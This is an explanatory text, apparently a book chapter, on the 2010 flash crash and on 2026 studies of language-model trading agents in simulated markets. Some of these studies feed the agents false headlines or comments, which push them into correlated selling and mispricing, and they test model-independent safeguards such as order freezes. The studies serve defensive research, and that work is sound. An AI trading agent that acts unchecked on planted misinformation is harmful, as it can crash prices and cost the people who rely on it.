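Better models make the supply chain much cheaper to run. Long and colleagues report that costs fell by 70% when they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, and by 82% when they replaced Llama 3.3 70B with the newer Llama 4 Maverick. They noticed the newer models often ordered up to a target stock level, a textbook policy, while the older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Size alone is a poor guide to performance, since the small Qwen model beat both GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

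In Jiang's experiment, using reasoning models at every tier cut total costs by 35% in the DeepSeek family and 12% in the GPT family, but barely changed how much variance grew along the chain. That growth went from 82% to 80% for DeepSeek and stayed at 74% for GPT. The stronger agents started with smaller swings but enlarged them at almost the same rate.

Consistency between runs has not clearly improved either. In the 20-week game, the standard deviation of cost was about $920 for GPT-4o mini and $960 for Llama 4 Maverick. These are 13% and 46% of the models' average costs, but Llama's percentage is higher mainly because its average cost is lower. All the models named here came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but a lower average cost would not be evidence of that. To find out, a firm would have to run the whole chain many times and look at the orders that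 reach the factory.

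## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. A steep fall that mostly reverses within minutes has since been called a *flash crash*. Unlike the tiers of a supply chain, traders all watch the same price. A large sale moves that price, and other traders' reactions can affect the first seller within seconds.

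### Who was trading

The fall began in the market for *futures*, contracts that fix a price today for a deal completed later. The E-mini S&P 500 is a futures contract that pays out in cash according to the value of an index of 500 large US companies. In May 2010 one contract covered about $55,000 worth of shares. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis and make money on them if the index drops.

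Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so *market makers* buy from people who want to sell now and sell to the next buyer, for a small profit on each contract. They try not to hold many contracts, because the price may drop before they sell. *High-frequency traders* do something similar by computer, within thousandths of a second. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) covers every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. It classifies only 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, but those 16 made up about a third of the volume on the earlier days. Nobody in this market had a duty to keep buying when prices fell.

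The orders waiting to be filled make up the *order book*. Anyone who wants to sell at once must accept the best price a waiting buyer offers, and when the buyers at that price run out, the next sale happens at a lower price. A market is *liquid* if it has enough waiting orders to absorb a large sale without much change in price.

### The afternoon, minute by minute

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report in September 2010. Prices had been falling all day, and liquidity was already thin. A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, then set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

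| Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, long-term buyers and others take the contracts. |
| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall much faster. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but their combined holdings grow by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting orders to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds. |
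| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall. |

*Arbitrageurs* spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market. They buy an asset where it is cheap and sell a near-equivalent where it is more expensive, which normally keeps the two prices close together. That afternoon they bought the falling E-mini and sold either shares or units of SPY, a fund that holds stock in the same 500 companies.

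Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Small investors had placed *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. Such an order limits one investor's loss, but when a falling price triggers many of them, their sales push the price down further and trigger more. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*). Prices like one cent came from *stub quotes*, placeholder orders that market makers had left in the order book without expecting anyone to trade on them.

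Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but if an investor's stop-loss order had sold at half the usual price, that sale stood.

### A seller that speeds itself up

Tying the pace of a sale to trading volume is meant to let a large seller sell faster without harming the market, since there should be more buyers when many people are trading. But volume also counts every resale of the same contract, so it can rise without more buyers.

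Suppose that traders unconnected with the program trade B contracts a minute, that the program sells S, and that each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the first sale. Total volume is then B + m · S, and in the next minute the program sells

S(next) = 0.09 · (B + m · S)

The loop therefore has an amplification factor of 0.09 · m. The program's sales settle at 0.09 · B / (1 − 0.09 · m) contracts a minute if this factor is below 1, and keep growing if it is above 1.

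In the three days before the crash, volume averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. If B is 5,900 and nobody resells the program's contracts, m is 1 and the program's sales settle at about 580 contracts a minute, so it needs a little over two hours to sell all 75,000. Sales settle at about 970 a minute if m is 5, and at about 5,300 if m is 10. If m is 12, sales keep growing, and their growth rate approaches 8% a minute. On 6 May the program sold its first 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes, more than four times as fast as it would have if m were 1.

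Nobody knows the value of m, and high-frequency traders also resold contracts from other sellers. But in the 14 seconds before the pause, they added 27,000 contracts to the volume. Under the 9% rule, this allowed the program to sell about 2,400 more, even though the high-frequency traders had bought only about 200 more than they sold.

A test against recorded prices and volumes from an ordinary day would not have revealed this loop, because recorded volume does not rise when the program sells. The same firm had sold on this scale before. According to the joint report, that time it combined manual trading with programs that took price, time and volume into account, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

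### When every trader cuts risk

The other loop began with the limits that high-frequency traders and market makers set, as a sensible precaution, on the number of contracts they hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. While the price was falling on 6 May, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. High-frequency traders and market makers could take less than a fifth of the difference. Most of the rest went to other short-term traders, including arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time.

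These limits tend to tighten when prices become erratic. Suppose each of 16 fast traders accepts a loss of up to $10,000 on a typical one-minute price move. If the price of a contract usually moves by $50 a minute, each trader can hold 200 contracts. If the moves triple to $150, each can hold only 66 and has to sell 134. One trader could do this with almost no effect on the price, since there were usually orders for about 500 contracts at the best price. If all 16 do it at once, they sell about 2,100, enough to use up the orders at several prices. The price then moves even more, and the limits tighten again.

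High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, and the price dropped further as they sold. The slower market makers waited until after the pause to sell the contracts they had bought. Traders could also limit their risk by cancelling orders or not placing new ones, which would show up in the order book but not in the record of trades. Buy orders for 1,050 contracts remained, and the mutual fund's program alone, selling at its average speed so far, could have filled them all in about 24 seconds.

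### What the fast traders contributed

In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US advisers to small investors named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause of the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They compared second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in price, both on the three earlier days and during the crash. This relationship did not change significantly for high-frequency traders while prices fell, but it did for the slower market makers, some of whom did not trade at all that day. The fall lasted only about 13 minutes, so the test could have missed a modest change, and the data do not include unfilled orders.

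The unchanged pattern could still do harm. On the earlier days, high-frequency traders made 34% of the sales to waiting buy orders at the best price. Their share rose to 55% just before that price dropped and was 15% just after. They were filling the last buy orders at the better price ahead of slower traders, and they behaved similarly on 6 May. This brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but in a falling market it removes some of the last remaining buyers.

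The 2014 working version of *The Flash Crash* therefore concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published paper's abstract omits that wording and reports only that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change. The earlier conclusion is still a fair reading of the evidence, but the size of the contribution is unknown. The researchers could not estimate the cost that high-frequency traders imposed on market makers because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data.

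### Fragmented markets and one-sided orders

Some researchers put more weight on *fragmentation*, the division of trading among many competing exchanges and other venues. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, built measures of fragmentation and found that they helped explain the extreme price moves. Fragmentation fits the second half of the crash, when some shares had only a few stray orders left. It explains the first half less well, because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange.

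A second version of the argument does apply to the E-mini. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down, so the fund could sell only to buyers in Chicago, even if there were willing buyers in New York. They call their evidence suggestive. If this is right, arbitrageurs harmed the futures market when they stopped, as well as harming the stock market while they were active.

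Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of equal volume and measured the imbalance between buying and selling in each. A market maker who keeps buying from a long run of sellers may suspect that they know something he doesn't, and may stop buying. The imbalance was abnormally high in the hours before the crash. This is evidence that the market was fragile, but an imbalance that lasted for hours cannot explain why prices collapsed at 2:41 p.m. in particular.

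A nervous, busy market was not enough to cause a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared the afternoon of 6 May with 9 August 2011, which had the heaviest message traffic in the exchange's history up to that point. The price followed a similar course during the same hour, but without the sudden plunge and recovery. They also found a previously unreported fault on 6 May. Reports of SPY trades took longer and longer to reach the public record, starting at about the time the crash began. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices they saw. But heavy trading could also have caused the delay, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

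### The spoofing case

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, at the request of the United States. Sarao had been *spoofing*, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. A large false order to sell makes the price look likely to fall, and other traders may lower their prices in response. According to Fortune (2016), Sarao had about $200 million of such orders in the E-mini market on the day of the crash, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times.

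Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. A court ordered Sarao to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in profits, as the CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book and creating artificial prices on several days, including 6 May, but did not admit causing the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no further prison time because Sarao had helped identify other market cheats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

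Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. The orders were priced well away from the best price, so nobody would trade with them unless the market moved. On the days the researchers examined, imbalances that deep in the book had almost no effect on later prices. At about $55,000 a contract, Sarao's $200 million of orders also amounted to only about 3,700 contracts, which he did not intend to sell, while the mutual fund's program sold 35,000 before the pause.

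In their view, as in the joint report, the large sell order placed in an already stressed market is enough to explain the crash. They can't entirely clear Sarao, because some trading programs may have read the deep part of the order book and withdrawn in response to the imbalance there. Outsiders have no access to those programs, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the false orders.

### Where individual conduct ends as an explanation

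Sarao's conduct was illegal and would have been just as wrong without a crash, so he was not a well-behaved agent. His case matters here mainly because a market would be very fragile if a few thousand false orders could determine whether it crashed, whether or not those orders were legal.

The sell program is harder to classify. Wanting to hedge was reasonable, and the program followed its instructions. But selling this much with no limit on price or time was a poor design, like the bookseller's pricing program without a ceiling, and a careful reviewer could have objected to it without knowing about the other traders. How badly it was designed depends partly on how it sold. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never used orders that take a waiting buyer's price. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own data, found that half its sell orders were market orders, which do take a waiting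 buyer's price.

The program's selling was not enough to cause the collapse on its own. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, yet the price rose the whole time. Its rule had not changed, but the buyers who had been leaving during the collapse had returned.

The clearest examples of well-behaved agents are the market makers who bought as the price fell but only up to a limit, the arbitrageurs who brought two prices back together, and the investors who used stop-loss orders. They were all following ordinary, prudent rules. The high-frequency traders are a less clear example, since their habit of getting ahead of slower traders imposes a cost even on calm days. But they had the same habit on 3, 4 and 5 May, when the market did not crash. Examining any of these traders more closely on those days would not have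 shown what they would do together on the 6th.

### Five seconds without trading

The pause at 2:45:28 came from an existing Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard against cascades of stop orders. If filling those orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a percent at the time, the exchange's computer stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders. Trading then restarts with an auction that matches waiting orders at a single price.

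The five-second pause was long for programs that trade in milliseconds. During such a pause, nobody can trade ahead of anybody else, and a trader who thinks the price is too low can place a buy order without the risk that it will be filled halfway through a plunge. The pause did little about the volume loop, because the sell program counted volume over a whole minute, of which five seconds is about 8%, and the program sold faster afterwards. So if the pause ended the crash, it did so by bringing back buyers.

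The timing supports this, because the recovery began almost immediately after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommended wider use of short pauses. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because shortly after the pause the delay in the SPY reports reached 90 seconds. At that point the rules required late trades to be labelled, so traders could again tell old prices from new ones. The pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

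### Limit Up-Limit Down

Individual shares had no comparable safeguard on 6 May. The exchanges introduced a simple one within weeks, and in 2013 they began to replace it with *Limit Up-Limit Down*, which bans trades outside a price band around the average price of the past five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies during most of the day, and wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

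With an average price of $40, Accenture could have traded no lower than $38 before a pause. The band follows the price, so a share can still fall a long way over an hour if people want to sell it, but it can't fall to one cent just because there is no buyer for a few seconds.

The hardest test of the trading pauses came on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Most were in *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Arbitrageurs keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they could not do this reliably while the fund or some of its shares had stopped trading. Some funds fell far below the value of what they owned. Each pause followed a sensible rule for one security, but together the pauses weakened the link between fund prices and the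 value of their holdings, which the market needed. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

The recent record is quieter. The LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page lists no "clearly erroneous" trades, which exchanges may cancel, for the last quarter of 2024. The plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the bands, but it also found that some securities can spend much of a day in a *straddle state*. In this state, the best offer on one side of the market lies outside the band, so nobody can accept it, but the conditions for a pause are not met. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator run the plan and write these reports, so their findings are not independent. A quiet year also provides little evidence of how well the bands would work on another afternoon like 6 May.

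The bands apply to US shares and funds during the normal trading day, but the plan's committee is working on bands for overnight trading. Flash events also occur in other markets. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds, among the most heavily traded assets in the world, rose sharply and fell back within minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be a normal feature of automated markets.

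## Language-model traders in simulated markets

Researchers can rerun a crash in a simulated market as often as they like, with and without language-model agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three models trade a share. They then put up to 800 agents that traded the way those models did into a simulated market for an hour.

### How the models trade

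Wang and Saxena showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 market situations each, three times per situation. Each situation included the share's recent prices, the agent's holding of 300 shares and its profit or loss so far. The price had moved by between −6% and +6% in five minutes, and the agent either had just bought its shares or was already down 3% on them. Half of the situations also included an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation for its accounting.

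Without the headline, the three models behaved differently. Luna never traded on a price change alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the holding already showed a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall if its holding was new, but sold in up to a third of cases if the holding was at a loss. Investors follow all of these policies, and the DeepSeek agent's orders, read one at a time, would look like those of a cautious trader cutting its losses.

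### Two shocks without an attacker

The simulated share is worth $100 throughout the hour. Value traders know this, and for every dollar the price is below $100 they buy 80 shares a second. If everyone else together sells S shares a second, the gap G between $100 and the price changes, apart from some random noise, at the rate

dG/dt = λ · (S − 80 · G)

The price impact λ is how much selling one share lowers the price. It starts at 0.04 cents and rises up to fivefold when the price becomes erratic, to reflect how waiting orders thinned out in 2010. The gap stops growing at G = S/80, when the value traders buy as fast as the others sell.

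In the first shock, a large investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. The second shock imitates the 2010 crash, with 220,000 shares sold in five minutes. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%. Without agents, the price recovers from both sales within minutes.

Wang and Saxena then added agents with 300 shares each. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes, which is how long they measured a popular open-source trading program taking. With 400 agents that trade like DeepSeek, the 9.2% fall grew to 17.3%, an amplification factor of about 1.9. With 800, it grew to 23.7%. The smaller shock led to a flash crash, which they define as a fall of at least 5%, in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% of runs with 300.

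In the larger crash, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their shares at prices at least 5% below the true value. Their owners ended the hour 6.9% worse off than if the agents had done nothing.

Gemini agents did less damage than DeepSeek agents because some of them bought during the fall. The smaller shock became a crash in most runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, but it took 800 Gemini agents to cause crashes as reliably. Luna agents did not change the effect of either shock.

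The 94% figure is uncertain because the agents' behaviour in each market situation comes from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, the share of runs that crashed with 300 DeepSeek agents ranged from 40% to 100%. The finding that the larger crash deepens is much more certain, because the fall with 400 agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%.

### What sets the threshold

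The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, the same number the large investor sells in the smaller shock. The investor takes ten minutes to sell them, but the agents can sell all of theirs within one four-minute decision cycle. That is 500 shares a second, enough to lower the price by another $6.25. The table shows this drop combined with the 9.2% fall, along with the same calculation for faster agents.

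| DeepSeek agents decide every | Shares they can sell per second | Total fall by the formula | Total fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 500 | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 1,000 | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 2,000 | 34.2% | 35.9% |

Faster agents make the crash much worse, mainly because they squeeze the same sales into less time, giving the value traders less chance to absorb them. This differs from the shower example, where delay did the harm.

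Bunching of sell orders probably explains most of the remaining difference between the formula and the simulation. Each agent sells its whole holding in a single order, as the models did when Wang and Saxena tested them. When price impact is at its highest, one order lowers the price by 60 cents, and several may arrive within a few seconds.

Bunching matters most when all the agents read the same news. The false headline about the investigation reached nearly every agent, and all three models usually sold in response. The price held steady for four minutes while the agents were deciding, then dropped. With 200 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs crashed, and with 300 agents of any model, every run did. If 200 agents' orders arrived evenly, the price would fall by only about 3%. When Wang and Saxena kept price impact constant, so that bunched orders did less damage, none of the runs with 200 agents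 crashed.

The models' scepticism about news came partly from their memory of past events. When Gemini was shown a 2013 hoax tweet about explosions at the White House, it sold in only 28% of cases, and in most of the others it recognised the hoax. After the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Tests that replay famous events can therefore make a model look harder to fool than it is.

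It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every headline run. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade by September 2026, so 1,500 is about 1% of that number. Those agents would all have to trade the same share in the same way, however.

### Mixing models, roles and timing

If similarity among agents causes instability, making them less alike might reduce it. Wang and Saxena tried several ways of doing this. The next table starts with DeepSeek agents that share the same instructions and decision cycle, then shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

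| Population | Headline runs that crash, 200 agents | Same, 400 agents | Fall after the smaller sale, 400 agents | Fall in the 2010-sized crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 92% | 100% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 4.9% | 12.8% |
| Five investor roles | 4% | 100% | 7.9% | 14.1% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | – | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | – | 11.2% |
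| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 5.4% | 13.3% |

Mixing the models did not reduce the fall after the headline, because all three sell in response to it. Mixing did reduce the falls that began with a large sale, but mostly because the more stable models diluted the effect of the less stable ones. In the larger crash, 400 agents using a single model produced a fall of 9.2% with Luna, 17.3% with DeepSeek and 10.8% with Gemini. The mixture produced a fall of 12.8%, close to the average of 12.4%, so the models' errors did not cancel. Using only Luna would have worked better against this shock.

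The investor roles were a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader who follows price trends, a value investor, a cautious retiree and a day trader. Savers and value investors tend to keep their shares after bad news, so 200 agents rarely caused a crash. But the momentum traders introduced trend-following to some populations that had lacked it. Luna agents had ignored price changes before they were given roles, but 400 of them with the five roles turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run. Variety among agents therefore helps only if the added types respond less dangerously than the ones they replace.

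Spreading orders out in time worked better. Giving agents different decision cycles cut the share of 400-agent runs that crashed from 100% to 13%, without changing what the agents believe or want. But with 600 agents, 97% of runs still crashed. Splitting sales, like varying decision cycles, only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash.

### Halting an agent or selling its shares

The safeguards that worked best do not involve the language model. An *order freeze* stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within one minute. The threshold is three times the typical one-minute price move in a calm market, or only about 0.2% here. A *loss limit* stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding. The exchange pause is Limit Up-Limit Down, the price band that US exchanges introduced after 2010. The table gives the average deepest fall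 with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None, with agents | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss limit that halts the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its band follows the average price of the past five minutes, and the agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the band moves down with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused twice per run, which helped somewhat, but the agents' orders queued during the pauses and many of the sales still went through afterwards.

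The loss limit works well against crashes that begin with a falling price, because an agent reaches the limit before its own sale can do much harm. It works less well against crashes that begin with news, because an agent that reads the headline sells before it has any loss. With 400 agents, 6% of the runs that began with a headline still crashed.

The order freeze catches all three shocks because it responds to the first sharp fall, whatever caused it, and stops orders the models have already begun to work out. It also produces false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini trades more. Raising the threshold from three to five typical price moves reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and prices fell only slightly further after the shocks.

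Most investors would expect a loss limit to trigger a sale, as a stop-loss order does. One investor's sale barely affects the market, since selling 300 shares in calm conditions lowers the price by 12 cents. But when Wang and Saxena gave every agent the same 3% stop-loss, the share lost more than half its price in 400 of 450 shocks.

The collapse is so large because the agents hold 120,000 shares. Selling them all at once would lower the price by $48 at the price impact of a calm market, and the impact rises as the price falls. An initial fall of more than 3% is enough to trigger all the sales, because each sale pushes other agents past their own stop-loss limits. The broker carries out a stop-loss immediately, without waiting for the model, so the value traders have no time to buy. These sales also bypass the order freeze, and all 150 of the 2010-sized crashes ended in collapse even with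 the freeze on.

The 50 shocks without a collapse are probably those in which Luna agents faced the smaller sale. In that condition, the price falls only 2.6% on average and no agent's stop-loss triggers.

A halted agent keeps its shares, so its owner could be stuck with them if the bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's real value by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept the shares. With the order freeze and the loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. But the value in this test dropped only once, and the value traders knew about it immediately. An investor whose shares keep losing value for weeks would have more reason to want a stop-loss.

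These safeguards are simple, and conventional trading programs already use similar ones. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for language-model trading agents and found that none describes a way to halt trading that is independent of the model. Seven came with code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. This research code cannot place real orders, so a firm that connects it to a broker would have to add the limits itself.

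### Why a crowd's errors may not average out

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) work out how far similarity among traders stops their individual mistakes from cancelling out in a large crowd. They divide each agent's order into a part that pushes the price towards the share's true value and a remainder, r. The remainder, which need not be a mistake, includes responses to recent trends, analysts' opinions and the agent's remaining cash.

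Suppose the remainder has variance σ² for every agent, and any two agents' remainders have correlation ρ on average. The variance of the average over N agents contains N terms for single agents and N(N − 1) terms for pairs:

Var(average r) = (1/N²) · [N · σ² + N(N − 1) · ρσ²] = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second stays at ρσ². When the agents' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), they cancel in the average, as with traders who toss separate coins. When the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the average error of a thousand agents varies as much as the error of one.

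To measure ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and compared the remainders of their orders. Dividing the floor of 0.010 by a single model's variance of 0.021 gives a ρ of about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance at this correlation | Variance if agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

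By this measure, an unlimited number of traders would be about as steady as two independent ones. The 10,000 coin-tossing traders from the first section had a typical imbalance of 100 shares. At a correlation of 0.48, their typical imbalance would be about 6,900 shares.

The 0.48 comes from comparing seven different models, and agents that share one model would probably be more alike. On the other hand, the researchers averaged five answers per model and scenario before comparing them, which removed much of the randomness that would make individual agents less alike.

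A further formula shows how much mixing can achieve. Ross and colleagues split the remainder into a part common to agents with the same model, with variance σₐ², a part common to everyone in the market, σₚ², and a part of the agent's own. If a very large crowd divides equally among F models whose particular quirks are independent, the floor becomes

σₐ²/F + σₚ²

Suppose an agent's variance is 1, with 0.4 from its model, 0.3 from surroundings it shares with the other agents, and 0.3 unique to the agent. If all the agents use one model, the variance of their average cannot fall below 0.7, however many agents there are. Splitting them evenly among three models lowers this minimum to 0.43, and ten models lower it to 0.34, but adding models cannot bring it below 0.3. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the shared part came mainly from the agents' identical starting portfolios, which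 made them run out of cash or shares at similar times. A headline that every agent reads would also add to the shared part.

Even this is optimistic if the models' quirks are not independent. The more capable two models were on general tests, the more alike they traded, and capability explained about half of the variation in similarity between pairs. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. Buying models from several suppliers may therefore help less than it appears to.

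But there were only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one or two unusual models could produce much of the trend. Two models that both read an analyst's opinion sensibly will also place similar orders and score as similar, so the result doesn't mean that capable models make the same mistakes.

### When agreement helps the market

Similar traders can make prices more accurate, as long as they are right about what an asset is worth. Ross and colleagues tested this in a market where a share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, while others were language-model agents that received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

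As agents replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value with all three models tested. When all the traders were agents, the average error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This ranking matches how strongly each model traded on the difference between price and value. It has little to do with general capability, since Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error.

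The researchers then added eight comments to the text every agent read each round, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high. When only agents traded, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of random traders. Haiku's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 54% of the time and Sonnet's 42%, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless. Because all the agents read the same comments, adding more agents made the price less accurate.

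The test was harsh because the false comments unanimously told the agents in every round to trade on a lower estimate, whereas a real investor would usually find somebody who disagreed. Still, it shows that agreement among the agents can either steady or distort the price, depending on what they have read.

The paper's title somewhat overstates what its experiments show. Similarity increased with capability in the questionnaire, and shared misinformation did damage in the simulated market. But the experiments did not show that more capable models do more damage in that market. The market test used only three models, which differ in more than capability.

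### AI traders that ignore the crowd

*Herding* means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, replacing them with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The models herded less than the professionals had, although many economists expect AI to increase herding.

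In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier traders did. In one version, the price responds fully to each trade, so traders do best to follow their own signal. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price responds slowly, which can make it profitable to copy others. The AI agents then followed their own signal 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. When the AI agents ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd.

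A market of such agents might have fewer bubbles, but the agents' explanations suggest that they resisted the crowd because they had failed to learn from it. In one round of the second version, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, one had not traded, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that with a bad signal the share was worth 30, so it should sell.

That answer leaves out the earlier trades. In this version, about 95% of them come from traders with their own signals, so each purchase multiplies the odds of a high value by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same factor. After three more purchases than sales, the odds are about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal lowers them to about 4.9 to 1, which makes the share worth 83. A profit-maximising trader should therefore buy whether its signal is good or bad.

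In a revised version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) told the agents when copying others would be profitable. The agents then herded in 47% of decisions when the price adjusted slowly, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. No real firm could give its agents such perfect advice. But firms will train trading agents to make money, and this training could remove the reluctance to copy others that made the agents look safe.

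The original experiment used white for good signals and blue for bad ones. In another variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, and agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The average error rate across the four models was 25%. If most agents in a market ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all make the same mistake at once.

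The original paper explicitly leaves aside what happens when many traders use the same model. Each of its traders has its own signal, and following those signals makes the traders behave differently from one another. In a commentary, *AI and Financial Stability*, the economist Haoyang Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI agent when almost everything it can read is public. If every agent's own information is the same headline and they all follow it, they all sell together, even though none of them is herding in the experiment's sense.

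Other laboratory results are mixed. Hansen and Lee's *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that agents that knew a share's expected dividends priced it close to its true value. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders show pronounced forms of familiar human biases and act on their stated expectations more directly than people do. It also reports that changing the instructions could reduce these biases. The same model may therefore stabilise some markets and destabilise others, and a firm could change its effect by editing a prompt.

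### How far to trust simple price rules

The two 2026 market studies use different price rules, which affects what each can show. Ross and colleagues divide the agents' total order by the number of traders before applying it to the price. Doubling the number of agents therefore doesn't change the price if the new agents place the same orders as the existing ones, so this market cannot have a critical number of agents. Wang and Saxena use the undivided total, and each new agent adds another 300 shares to sell. In practice, some agents will bring new money to the market and others will replace people who already held the shares.

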